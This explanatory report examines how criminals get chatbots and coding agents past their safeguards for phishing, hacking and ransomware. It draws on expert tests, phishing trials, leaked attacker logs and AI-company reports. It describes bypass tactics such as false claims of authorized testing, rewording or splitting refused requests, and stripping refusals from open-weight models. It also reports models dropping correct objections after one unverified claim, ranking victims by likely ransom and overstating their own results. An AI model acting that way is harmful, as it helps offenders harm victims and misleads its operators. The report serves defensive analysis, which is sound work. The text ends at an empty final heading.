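SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO used a paid American account, which the company considers lower-risk and moderates under different rules. A criminal abroad with a free account might therefore find the safeguards harder to bypass, although a subscription is a small obstacle to someone who expects to profit from fraud. One of the four chatbots locked GAO's account, but only after it had provided the information.

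Getting a chatbot to write a scam email should generally take less time than any of this, because a fraudster may need only a few polite paragraphs. The investigators needed many detailed answers that fit together, on a subject that every company has strong reasons to block.

### From expert to ordinary criminal

Expert times could be longer or shorter than the time a criminal would need. The Institute's testers are much more skilled than most criminals, and the Institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar bypass. The testers also work with the companies, which give them access to the models, while a criminal has to experiment on accounts that the company can close at any time.

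But a criminal doesn't have to develop a bypass if somebody else has already done so. The Institute's 10-minute test, for example, used a publicly known weakness. Suppose an expert spends seven hours inventing a bypass, and 100 people then spend 10 minutes each applying it. Including the expert's time, the average is a little over 14 minutes per user, and it gets closer to 10 minutes as more people use the bypass.

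A copied bypass works only until the company fixes the weakness, and wide sharing probably hastens that, because a method that hundreds of people use is easier to notice. Davies's team reports the bypasses it finds and helps companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fix them. How long shared bypasses last has to be judged from the evidence from criminal forums. If they last for months, the seven hours hardly matters to anyone but the inventor, but if most stop working within days, somebody has to keep spending that time to find new ones.

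Software can also do part of the search. In its 2025 spotlight, GAO described automated attacks in which AI systems reword a refused request and judge the results until a version gets through. This reduces the hours a person has to spend, though it may take many attempts. GAO also mentioned researchers who claimed to have bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release. That figure is the time since release, and the researchers may have put in much more or much less than a day's work.

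A universal bypass is also more than most fraudsters need. Davies distinguishes it from getting a chatbot to say one harmful thing, because it has to work consistently over many exchanges. The Institute measures the time until the bypass works on a high proportion of the requests. An expert may have obtained the first prohibited answer hours earlier, and that could be enough for a fraudster who wants one good email. Someone running a scam over weeks, with a chatbot answering the victims, needs more consistent help and would benefit more from a universal bypass.

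The Institute warns that its measure of compliance doesn't capture whether a chatbot's answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Inaccurate or unusable answers limit what an unskilled person can do with advice on biology, and probably with malware that doesn't run. They limit fraud much less, because a fraudster can read an email and see whether it sounds convincing, at least in a language they know.

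A criminal who finds one chatbot too difficult to bypass can also try another, and the differences between companies in both the Institute's and Cisco's results suggest that this will often work. Open-weight models are even easier to bypass, because users can cheaply remove their trained refusals and the maker can't repair a copy on someone else's computer. According to a summary published with Davies's talk, they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed models. In late 2025, the Institute put the best freely available models four to eight months behind the best commercial ones in general ability. Strong safeguards on a commercial chatbot can thus delay criminals who need the newest abilities, though writing a scam email doesn't require them. The Institute considers the delay worthwhile because defenders can use the time to prepare.

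These measurements are somewhat old. The Institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, the newest OpenAI model in Cisco's comparison was GPT-5.4, and GAO ran its tests in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's automated tests of the newer GPT-6 Astra didn't measure how many hours a human expert would need to get past its safeguards.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), drawing on industry reports, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. GAO's summary of the case doesn't mention any bypass of safeguards, and attacking such poorly protected devices may have required little that a chatbot would refuse.

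## Experiments on whether people fall for the resulting emails

A bypass helps a fraudster only if people fall for the email it produces. In 2025, Reuters and Fred Heiding sent 108 older volunteers in California some of the scam emails that reporters had obtained from chatbots. Twelve of the volunteers clicked on a link.

### The trial on older volunteers

Heiding and Reuters recruited the volunteers through a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club. The volunteers were unpaid and consented to a behavioral study on emails, which a Harvard ethics committee had approved. Anyone who clicked saw a page that explained the study and asked a few questions. Nobody lost money or gave away bank details.

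The reporters generated several dozen emails with five chatbots and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive, according to the methods note in Carrier Management. This probably made the click rate higher than it would be for a typical chatbot email, though a criminal would also pick the best ones. But the volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received up to three within a few days, which Heiding and Lermen think may have made them more cautious than usual.

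The headline result of 11% is the share of volunteers who clicked (12 out of 108). But the volunteers received 268 emails in total, about 2.5 each, so only 4.5% of the emails succeeded (12 out of 268).

The difference matters because Reuters compared the 11% with a figure from Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company whose clients sent millions of test scam emails to their own employees in 2024. Recipients fell for 5.8% of those emails. The comparison makes the chatbot emails look almost twice as effective, but Proofpoint's figure is per email, and the equivalent figure for the chatbot emails is slightly lower, at 4.5%. If each email had a 5.8% chance of success, about 14% of people who received 2.5 emails would click at least once, compared with the 11% that Reuters cited.

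The chatbot emails weren't necessarily worse than Proofpoint's either. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.5% figure runs from about 2.6% to 7.7%, and employees at work may behave differently from older volunteers at home. The trial included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether a fraudster's own writing would have fooled fewer people.

The study is also too small to rank the chatbots. Meta AI's emails drew 8 clicks from 91 sent, Grok's 3 from 83 and Claude's 1 from 22, while DeepSeek's 40 and ChatGPT's 33 drew none. (These add up to 269 emails, one more than Heiding and Lermen's total.) If every email had the same 4.5% chance of drawing a click, ChatGPT's would still have drawn none about 22% of the time, and DeepSeek's about 16%.

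Chance is a less convincing explanation for Meta AI's lead. But the five chatbots contributed only nine emails, about two each, and an email's subject may matter more than which chatbot wrote it. Of the two Meta AI emails that drew clicks, one offered a discount program and the other offered free coffee, a subject the person making the request had chosen. The lack of clicks on ChatGPT's emails isn't evidence of better safeguards, since ChatGPT had still written them.

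### AI-written and human-written emails

Some earlier experiments did include human writers. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails by GPT-4 had a click rate of 30% to 44%, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using an expert set of rules and 19% to 28% for generic phishing emails.

A year later the gap had disappeared, at least in the small experiment that Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular recipient. The team recruited 101 people in and around universities, offered them a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails, revealing the real purpose only afterwards. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups.

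| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Reworked spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The security company Adaptive Security quotes the 54% and the 12% as the click rates of AI-generated and "traditional" phishing, and leaves out the human experts. The 12% came from old spam that the researchers had reworded until email programs accepted it. Skilled people did as well as the AI, so the gap between 12% and 54% reflects how good and relevant the emails were, and a person could have produced the same improvement.

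Even the tie between AI and experts is weak evidence. With about 25 people in each group, 54% means 13 or 14 clicks, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. The emails also differed in kind, because the experts wrote one invitation to join a research project for their whole group, while the AI searched for each recipient online and wrote a separate email.

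The AI clearly saved labor. It researched and wrote each email for about four cents, while the team needed an average of 34 minutes to do the same work by hand. The models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal version of the study, reports the same 101 participants, so it isn't a second confirmation.

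Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, ran a much larger comparison on 9,129 employees of an American university. They gave identical instructions to GPT-4 and to a communications professional. The resulting emails were about equally effective overall, though GPT-4's message about an upcoming solar eclipse did better than the professional's. The team had lightly edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in qualities such as urgency and personalization, which may have hidden some of the professional's skill. The instructions described ordinary workplace messages and did not mention phishing, so they contained nothing that would obviously trigger a refusal from GPT-4.

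Many fraudsters presumably write less well than a communications professional. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) instead compared GPT-4 with students who wrote text messages under time pressure. The 25 participants said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students', but with so few people the difference may be due to chance. None of these experiments tested fraudsters writing in a language they barely know, who probably have the most to gain from a chatbot.

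### Results from real workplaces

Phishing emails from the same chatbot can work very well in one workplace and poorly in another. In *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) sent simulated phishing emails to employees of three companies based mainly in Central Europe. A free version of ChatGPT wrote one email, which used public information about the company to invite employees to a staff survey. The researchers wrote another, a standard warning about a blocked account. Both led to a fake login page.

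| Company | Account warning: visited the page, out of those who opened the email | ChatGPT survey: visited the page, out of those who opened the email |
|---|---|---|
| Small (hospitality) | 2 of 9 | 8 of 12 |
| Medium (finance) | 12 of 312 (3.9%) | 125 of 397 (31.5%) |
| Large (manufacturing) | 936 of 11,538 (8.1%) | 499 of 11,025 (4.5%) |

At the medium-sized company, ChatGPT's email did eight times as well as the warning, but at the large one it did little more than half as well. Weinz and colleagues did not test the difference statistically because the emails had different subjects. Employees can ignore a survey more easily than a blocked account. The researchers suggest that a single message about company affairs may appeal less to the varied staff of a multinational.

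These percentages also depend on the denominator. Weinz and colleagues count only people who opened the email, which is sensible for judging the text. But a criminal has to send the unopened emails too, and as a share of all emails sent, the 31.5% falls to 21% and the 4.5% to 2.8%.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison so far. It tested generic and personalized emails on about 7,700 staff of a German university, with an AI-written and a human-written version of each.

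| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized, AI-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report 10.0% for the AI's personalized emails because, for those emails only, they divide by the number sent. This makes little difference to the result.

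Among the generic emails, those written by GPT-4o did about as well as an adapted template from the university's own phishing training. A fraudster who already has a decent template would therefore gain few extra clicks by asking a chatbot for another.

Personalization helped, but people did it better than the AI. A senior security researcher who spent five minutes looking up each target and two minutes writing each email got more than twice the AI's click rate. The human rate is imprecise because it is based on only 99 emails, but even the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, about 17%, is well above the AI's rate. The AI was far cheaper, at about three cents per email and roughly 30 cents per click. The researcher spent about half an hour per click.

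Czybik and colleagues say that AI personalization almost triples the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. They could personalize emails only for people with information online, whereas most of the generic emails went to people without any. Among people with information online, the click rate for generic emails was between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the subgroup and the email. People with the most extensive profiles clicked on the AI's personalized emails about half as often as other recipients, apparently because the model paraphrased long profiles into vaguer messages.

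Czybik and colleagues generated the personalized emails with open-weight models on their own hardware, but they still relied partly on a commercial model. Small open-weight models often struggled to write well-structured emails, so the researchers first trained theirs on example phishing emails that GPT-4o had written for fictitious people. OpenAI's safeguards could have blocked that step. A consumer chatbot might also do the other steps better. In a small additional test, ChatGPT compiled better profiles of the targets than the local models did, but the researchers sent no emails based on those profiles in the main trial, so the effect on clicks is unknown.

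The university had also told its staff about the phishing exercise beforehand, without giving exact dates, which probably lowered all four click rates. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing the emails than for predicting how many people a real campaign would fool.

### From a click to a loss

A criminal earns nothing from a click alone. The email also has to get through the spam filters before anyone can click, and most of the workplace trials arranged for their messages to bypass these filters.

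When Weinz and colleagues set up their own server for the small company, Gmail put their test messages in the junk folder and other providers blocked them entirely. Google also blocked the fake login page until the researchers reported it as harmless. The company had to approve the sender before the trial could go ahead. By contrast, when Czybik and colleagues tested the commercial filter at the German university, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails. Good wording may get an email past a filter that looks for suspicious text, but it doesn't help if the filter blocks the sender or a web address.

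Some people who click then become suspicious. At the two larger companies in the trial by Weinz and colleagues, about half of those who reached the fake page through ChatGPT's email entered their login details. The trial on older volunteers didn't measure this step, because a click led straight to the explanation. The 11% of volunteers whom Heiding and Lermen describe as "compromised" had only opened a link.

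None of these trials could ethically measure whether people went on to lose money. Bethany and colleagues cite a study of real phishing campaigns in which at least 7.42% of visitors to the fake pages gave up their credentials and later suffered fraudulent transactions. Combined with the 4.5% click rate from the older volunteers, this would mean that 1,000 delivered emails produce 45 clicks and about three victims. If filters stopped 95% of the emails, the criminal would have to send 20,000 to get the same three victims. This is only a rough illustration, since the figures come from different groups of people and different scams.

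Banks can also stop a fraud after the victim has been fooled. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician who clicked on one of Meta AI's emails, told Reuters that he had given his credit card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

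## Attackers' own chat logs

Researchers and reporters played the criminal in all of these tests and trials, whereas prompt logs record what actual offenders do. The logs of coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor often include the model's answers and the commands it ran, so anyone who obtains the files can read the whole exchange, including each refusal and what the user did next.

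AI companies choose the cases in their own reports but have no control over which logs are found on an exposed server. The security company that finds the logs still decides which ones to write about.

### Refusals that gave way

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published a study of logs from attackers who had used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection on any of these products. Most of the time the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied without proof. Talos found no sophisticated technique for evading the safeguards.

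These findings can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. Talos calls its collection significant but doesn't say how many logs or offenders it contains, and gives no overall count of refusals. It chose its published cases to cover a wide range of activity, so they may not be typical. The logs come from careless people, and they probably also overrepresent people who had some success, because someone who gives up after the first refusal won't leave a server of tools and stolen data for investigators to find. Cisco also sells security products, and Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, advised companies in the Axios interview not to trust the models' safeguards and to build their own.

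The study is even weaker evidence about ordinary scam writing. OpenAI stores ChatGPT conversations on its own servers, so a fraudster who asks for an email in a browser leaves no comparable log behind. Most of Talos's cases involve hacking, where a claim of permission is plausible because security testers do attack systems with the owner's consent.

One case does involve deceptive email. A bulk-mail operator planned to send tens of millions of old addresses what looked like account notices from a website called Tubely, to find out which addresses were still in use. The AI tool objected that many of the recipients had never signed up to the site, and described the plan as "phishing-adjacent". The operator disputed the law, then said the addresses belonged to the site's former users. The tool accepted this single unverified claim and dropped its objection. Unprompted, it also offered an innocent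 explanation for the names of the address files, which suggested that the addresses belonged to other companies' customers.

Talos found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the site had collected people's address books and sent invitations to their contacts. Even without this history, the tool could have taken the file names as a warning. The messages were policy updates that recorded whether anyone opened them, so the scheme was closer to spam than to phishing. Still, it took little to reverse the tool's correct judgment about deceptive mail.

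In another case, a user with little understanding of programming asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test the defenses of a home network. The model asked some questions about the target and then built a basic tool. It began to refuse only later, when the user complained about faults and the conversation turned to Android televisions. The user kept insisting that the devices were their own virtual machines, and the model kept objecting.

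Talos writes that the user already seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes the user as "eventually controlling" them, which could suggest that the AI tool had captured them. Talos doesn't report an attack on anyone, and says the user could perhaps have made money from the televisions if the model had continued to comply with the requests.

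Other refusals held, at least for a while. A Brazilian user, who may have been doing legitimate security consulting some of the time, asked for a form that would collect people's login details under the pretense of a personnel matter. The model identified the purpose and refused. Of the cases Talos published, this request comes closest to phishing. The model also refused to run attack software against a live website without written authorization, but in other conversations a brief claim of ownership was enough to start password attacks.

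The models also frequently demanded proof of authorization from an apparent novice who was looking for flaws to report for a reward. They sometimes proceeded after the user merely repeated that the work was part of a reward program. One actor spent a long time arguing with a model that refused before switching to an uncensored one. The safeguards delayed some users considerably, which fits poorly with Talos's broad statement that they accomplished little when they did engage. Criminals on underground forums also report more trouble with refusals than Talos does.

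Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reports that Sophos, another security company, also saw attackers pose as security testers in a number of cases over the year to June 2026, including attacks on Mexican government bodies. The excuse works because it's often true. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Biasini says he finds it hard to see how a model can support legitimate testers and still keep out criminals who do the same kind of work.

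This may also explain why the safeguards appear to do so much worse in the logs than in the UK AI Security Institute's fraud tests, which used a fixed list of requests. The attackers in the logs gave an excuse and, if that failed, tried again.

### What novices could not do

Talos also found that the attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved. Novices could write malicious programs that worked, but the programs did little and the novices had trouble updating or improving them. Experienced attackers built highly effective hacking platforms or found a series of previously unknown software flaws to report or sell.

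The operator with the televisions shows the problem novices face. Someone who doesn't understand a program has to ask the model for help whenever the program breaks, and each request gives the safeguards another chance to work. In this case the safeguards failed to stop the operator's first request for the tool but hindered every repair. Fraudsters who only want text don't face this obstacle, because a scam email needs no repairs after it has been sent.

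The bulk-mail operator knew a great deal about email but was not a software developer. The AI tool did nearly all of the engineering, sometimes from instructions only a few words long. Throughout the recorded period, the system failed to attach a valid digital signature, which mail providers use to check that a message comes from the domain it names. Gmail eventually began limiting how many messages it would accept. In a substantial share of the sessions, the tool was fixing problems caused by its own earlier changes. The operator had enough experience to notice implausible reports, such as one that all 2,050 messages had arrived, which a beginner might have believed.

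A third attacker, probably a French speaker, had more success with moderate skills. This person used AI to turn public research on React2Shell, a known flaw in web software, into a system that found vulnerable servers and copied passwords, access keys and source code from them. The target list contained 9,180 internet hosts, and the collected files appear to come from 54 of them, or 0.6%. This rate is unreliable because the attacker also noted an original list of 90 million web addresses, and one scan had passed line 18 million. But even a tiny success rate can be worthwhile when a computer does the searching. The operation also produced 138 working configurations for sending bulk email.

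Talos rates this attacker as a novice-to-intermediate programmer and an intermediate operator of such systems. Some of the software's features didn't work as advertised, and Talos saw no sign of original research into software flaws. It recovered the attacker's standing instructions to the AI tool, but no conversations. The case is therefore evidence of what a moderately skilled person can build with AI, but not of how often the model refused.

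Talos's clearest evidence of criminal income comes from a case where AI's role is uncertain. A Turkish-speaking attacker got into other people's file-sharing programs, most still protected by default passwords, and used their computers to mine cryptocurrency. At the peak, 582 machines were mining, and records show payments to the attacker's digital wallet. The attacker used AI to manage servers and fix software, but the recovered conversations don't directly connect AI to the mining tools, so the default passwords may have helped the attacker more than AI did.

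Among the more skilled attackers, the operators of a toolkit named Hephaestus divided each attack among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which was given the full objective. The toolkit could go from investigating a target to establishing a lasting foothold without human help. It compromised a series of organizations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign of refusals. The operators' skill seems to have helped them both build the most capable system and design it so that it rarely triggered the safeguards.

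The finding about skill is partly circular, because Talos judged each attacker's skill partly by the quality of the same projects whose success it wanted to explain. It may have labeled someone a novice because their software was poor. Talos also had no way to know what any of the attackers could have done without AI. An expert might have built much of an impressive tool anyway, while a novice with a crude tool might otherwise have had none, so the novice may have gained more from AI. Still, the finding that many AI-assisted criminals get mediocre results is somewhat more credible because a company that sells protection has little commercial reason to report it.

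### The amateur who breached 14 companies

An amateur in a separate case got further than Talos's novices, breaking into at least 14 companies in 2026, mostly with Claude Code but also with Codex. He had installed both agents on a server he had hacked, and the server's owner downloaded his working directory before cleaning up the machine. The owner gave the directory to the malware researchers at OALABS, who published their analysis in June as *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*.

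Across the more than 1,000 sessions in the directory, OALABS counted nine policy violations from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from GPT-5.2-Codex. The attacker presented his requests as authorized security testing and could usually get past a block by rewording the request. OALABS itself triggered several Claude policy violations just by building a tool to analyze his logs.

The figure of ten may understate how often the models refused, because a model can also refuse in an ordinary reply, and it isn't clear that OALABS counted those. The total number of sessions may also be slightly misleading. OALABS describes them all as the attacker's, but the Claude installation had belonged to a software developer, and OALABS found logs of the developer's earlier web projects in the same directory. Neither problem changes the result much, since 14 companies lost control of data despite the safeguards.

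The attacker in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) needed little knowledge. He often gave vague instructions and let Claude find the exposed services, write the attack code and collect the data. He was inexperienced enough to ask Claude to edit his resume, which contained his full name and a link to his LinkedIn profile.

He had more trouble turning the stolen data into money. Most of the ten blocks came at this stage, when the models often flagged selling stolen data as unlikely to be part of a legitimate test. He still eventually got a list of options, including extortion and business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to redirect payments. Claude also ranked the companies by how much ransom they might pay. But the logs contain no evidence that he earned anything. *Amateur Hacker Used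 Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that he also tried and failed to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency.

This partly supports Talos's view that skill sets the limit, though here the limit was skill at extortion. Claude made up for the technical skill the attacker lacked, and he got into far more systems than he could have alone. But extortion takes other abilities, such as negotiating with a victim and collecting the money without getting caught, and a list of strategies doesn't provide them. He may also have sold data in ways that left no trace in the logs.

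The attacker copied his Claude installation from the developer's hacked server instead of paying for it, and he kept other stolen installations in archived folders. Axios reports that some of the attackers in Talos's study also appeared to use stolen company accounts. If Anthropic bans a stolen account, the rightful owner loses a subscription and the thief only has to steal another account. Checks on who is asking for help with security work have a similar weakness, because a thief who takes over a verified tester's account might get the tester's permissions.

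OALABS still opposes stricter refusals. One of its researchers, a professional reverse engineer, argues that blocks on harmless work already frustrate people in his field, and that an attacker could probably do the same with a less restricted model. The models used were also at least one generation old by the time of the report. OALABS doubts that even people can reliably tell an authorized test from a real attack by looking at the work. This doubt seems justified for network break-ins, but less so for the later requests about extortion and theft, where the models did detect something wrong.

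### The Aur0ra ransomware group

Logs from Aur0ra, a ransomware group that appeared in 2026, show how established criminals use coding agents. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The Israeli company Gambit Security found a server the group had left exposed and recovered 28 chat sessions with the coding agent Cursor, which was running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies*, Satter (2026) reviewed portions of the chats for Reuters and identified six of the victims, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products and a Louisiana title insurer.

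The agent refused a handful of requests, but the refusals seem to have hindered the hackers very little. They almost always got past them by starting again and insisting that the work was a test. In one log, the model's reasoning treated this claim as proof that the work was legal. Even five refusals in 28 sessions would be a much higher rate than in the 14-company case, though the two teams may not have counted the same things.

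Gambit's director of threat intelligence, Eyal Sela, estimated that the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster" by taking over manual steps. This was his impression, given in an interview, and Gambit had no comparison with the same hackers working without AI. Reuters reported that it could not determine how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins.

The estimate is also ambiguous, because 30% to 50% could mean an increase in the hackers' speed or a cut in the time they needed. A task that takes 30 hours by hand would take 20 to 23 hours under the first reading and 15 to 21 under the second. The saving for a whole attack would be smaller, because the agent did only part of the work. If that part normally took half of the total time and the agent halved it, the whole attack would take 25% less time.

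The agent appears less capable in Gambit's written report than in the interview. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026), the hackers used the agent against ten victims in April and May, and gave it login details or other existing access to each network. Most of its commands failed at the first attempt. Some worked after several revisions, and others never did.

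Sophos later described a more capable operation. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos recovered files from Cursor in late August that showed agents mapping networks, searching for passwords and moving between computers with little human input. The agents gained administrative control of some networks, and the owners of three of those networks later appeared on Aur0ra's website for leaking stolen data. People still carried out the initial break-ins and deployed the ransomware. The group at first used Anthropic's models almost exclusively, then added models from xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. Sophos thinks the change may reflect a move from building tools to attacking companies, so it isn't clear evidence that Anthropic's safeguards drove the hackers away.

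Unlike the amateur, Aur0ra's hackers could turn access into money. CloudSEK, a Singapore-based security company, counted more than 20 compromised organizations in nine countries and traced a ransom payment from one of them. Its analysis apparently relies on the same exposed server as Gambit's, so the two don't independently confirm each other. CloudSEK also doesn't separate the victims the hackers attacked using AI from the rest. A coding agent mainly saves time for hackers who, like this group, already have stolen logins, ransomware and a way to collect payments.

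A newer case suggests that agents can now do more of the work. In September 2026 Gambit recovered the server of a criminal who was attacking online retailers. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reports that the criminal's agents ran almost the entire attack without supervision. In six days the criminal launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree. The agents usually gained access in less than a day, and the campaign took at least 600,000 credit card records from two companies. Some of Gambit's evidence is the agents' own claims, which may be exaggerated, but Gambit also found the stolen data itself and found card-stealing code on live websites.

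Anthropic goes further, saying that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. This is hard to reconcile with Talos's finding if skill means the ability to write attack code, because the agents increasingly write that code. The retail operator still had to assemble a system that could attack dozens of companies a day, and had to know what to do with stolen cards. But once such a system exists, attacking each additional company costs the system's owner about $25.

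## Reports from AI companies and from people forced to run scams

AI companies can see what happens on most of their customers' accounts, so they could report much more about how criminals use chatbots than anyone can learn from a few exposed logs. But they mostly publish selected cases, with few overall figures.

### An extortionist and a ransomware seller

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organizations' data and then threatened to publish it. According to the report, the operation may have affected at least 17 organizations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and in a few cases more.

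Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, disguised malicious programs as Microsoft software and sorted the stolen records. It also wrote the ransom notes and used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand. Anthropic thinks AI can give a single criminal the impact of a team.

Anthropic says that such attacks would be more difficult and time-consuming by hand, which suggests that AI mainly made them faster. It doesn't say exactly what this criminal could have done alone, but they probably had some experience, because they gave Claude detailed instructions on which attack methods to use.

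Those instructions falsely described the work as authorized security testing, the same excuse that appears in many of the recovered logs. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused, if it ever did. The company found the operation through an ad hoc investigation and only afterwards began building a classifier for this kind of activity. It also doesn't say whether any victim paid, so the criminal may have made anywhere from nothing to millions of dollars.

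A ransomware seller in Britain apparently had much less skill. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025, charging $400 for the basic program, $800 for a kit with a control panel and $1,200 for a tool that hides programs from antivirus software. Anthropic believes the seller couldn't have written the encryption, evaded security software or fixed faults without Claude's help.

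If that's right, Claude didn't just save the seller time but let them do something they couldn't do before. But Anthropic seems to have inferred the lack of skill largely from the seller's dependence on Claude, and people also delegate work they know how to do. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who relied heavily on Claude to write code but knew well how Windows works.

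The seller charged so little that it would take 63 sales of the most expensive product to match the smallest ransom demand in the extortion case. A buyer could still do damage worth far more than the price. Anthropic doesn't link the ransomware to any particular attack, and it gives no sales figures and, again, no count of refusals. It banned the seller's account and added ways to detect malware on its platform, but any copies already sold would have kept working.

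### 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed many more cases: 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only banned accounts with enough detail to match the user's activity to a standard catalog of attack techniques.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity caused or could have caused. Technical skill counts toward the score, but its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a user tried predicted risk about as poorly. A better predictor was whether the user had Claude work inside a network they had already broken into.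 The 54 accounts whose users had Claude help them move between computers averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

Guru and colleagues conclude that technical skill is a weak guide to how dangerous an AI-assisted offender is. Cisco Talos found that attackers' skill largely determined what they achieved, but the two studies measured different things. Talos looked at how well the attackers' projects worked. Anthropic's score rises when the model does more of the work, and it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A novice who needs help with everything can therefore score as high as an expert who needs little help but could do more harm.

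The choice of accounts may also have weakened the correlation, because unskilled users who attempt very little may rarely leave enough detail to analyze. The sample would then be missing many unskilled, low-risk people. The result is a good reason to take unskilled offenders seriously, but it doesn't show that skill no longer matters.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also write that the number of offenders is growing, but a selected sample can't establish that. The analysis covers only violations of the cybersecurity rules, so it provides little evidence about ordinary fraud. About 80% of the users worked with Claude Code, which isn't needed to write a scam email.

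### New abilities or faster routine work

OpenAI and Google describe smaller changes than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) says the company had closed and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, about two a month. This total includes hacking, propaganda and state surveillance as well as fraud, and a network can be a few accounts or many.

OpenAI writes that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" in the hacking cases, but the offenders still got help. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests but wrote separate pieces of code that could each have a legitimate use, and the developer probably assembled them elsewhere. A Chinese-speaking group used ChatGPT to draft phishing emails in several languages and adjust their tone. OpenAI calls these emails ready to send, although the group left implausible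 contact details in the signatures.

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of requests behind the word "consistently", so readers can't calculate a refusal rate. OpenAI also decides which requests count as outright malicious. If it puts the requests that ChatGPT granted in what it calls the "gray zone", its refusal record will look perfect however much help the offenders received.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last three months of 2025. Google saw attackers work faster with Gemini but found no breakthroughs. Most of the report's examples involve government-backed groups. An Iranian group used Gemini to research targets and invent plausible reasons for contacting them. Another group used it to look for email addresses and soon afterwards sent phishing emails to the same accounts. This is one of the few cases in which a company connected chatbot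 use to a real phishing campaign.

Google gives a fairly clear account of one refusal, in which a Chinese group tried to create prohibited tools and Gemini refused. The group used Gemini several days a week for research and for fixing code. Safeguards did not stop criminals from getting five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, to produce fake computer-repair instructions. The criminals then advertised links to those conversations, and people who followed the instructions installed software that steals browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Google disabled accounts and other assets linked to the groups it describes, but does not give a total or a refusal rate.

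The companies disagree partly because they use different baselines. OpenAI asks whether its models gave offenders anything they couldn't have found in public sources, while Anthropic asks what a particular offender could have done alone. Ransomware is nothing new by OpenAI's standard, but writing it was a new ability for the seller in Britain if Anthropic is right about their skills. Neither baseline quite measures uplift, because some offenders can't follow public instructions, and some who can't write ransomware may still be able to buy it.

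Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's view in one respect. In September 2026 it wrote that none of the hacking operations in its latest report depended on an entirely new technique, but that their cost had fallen because AI now does much of the work that used to require a team.

### Translation in the scam compounds

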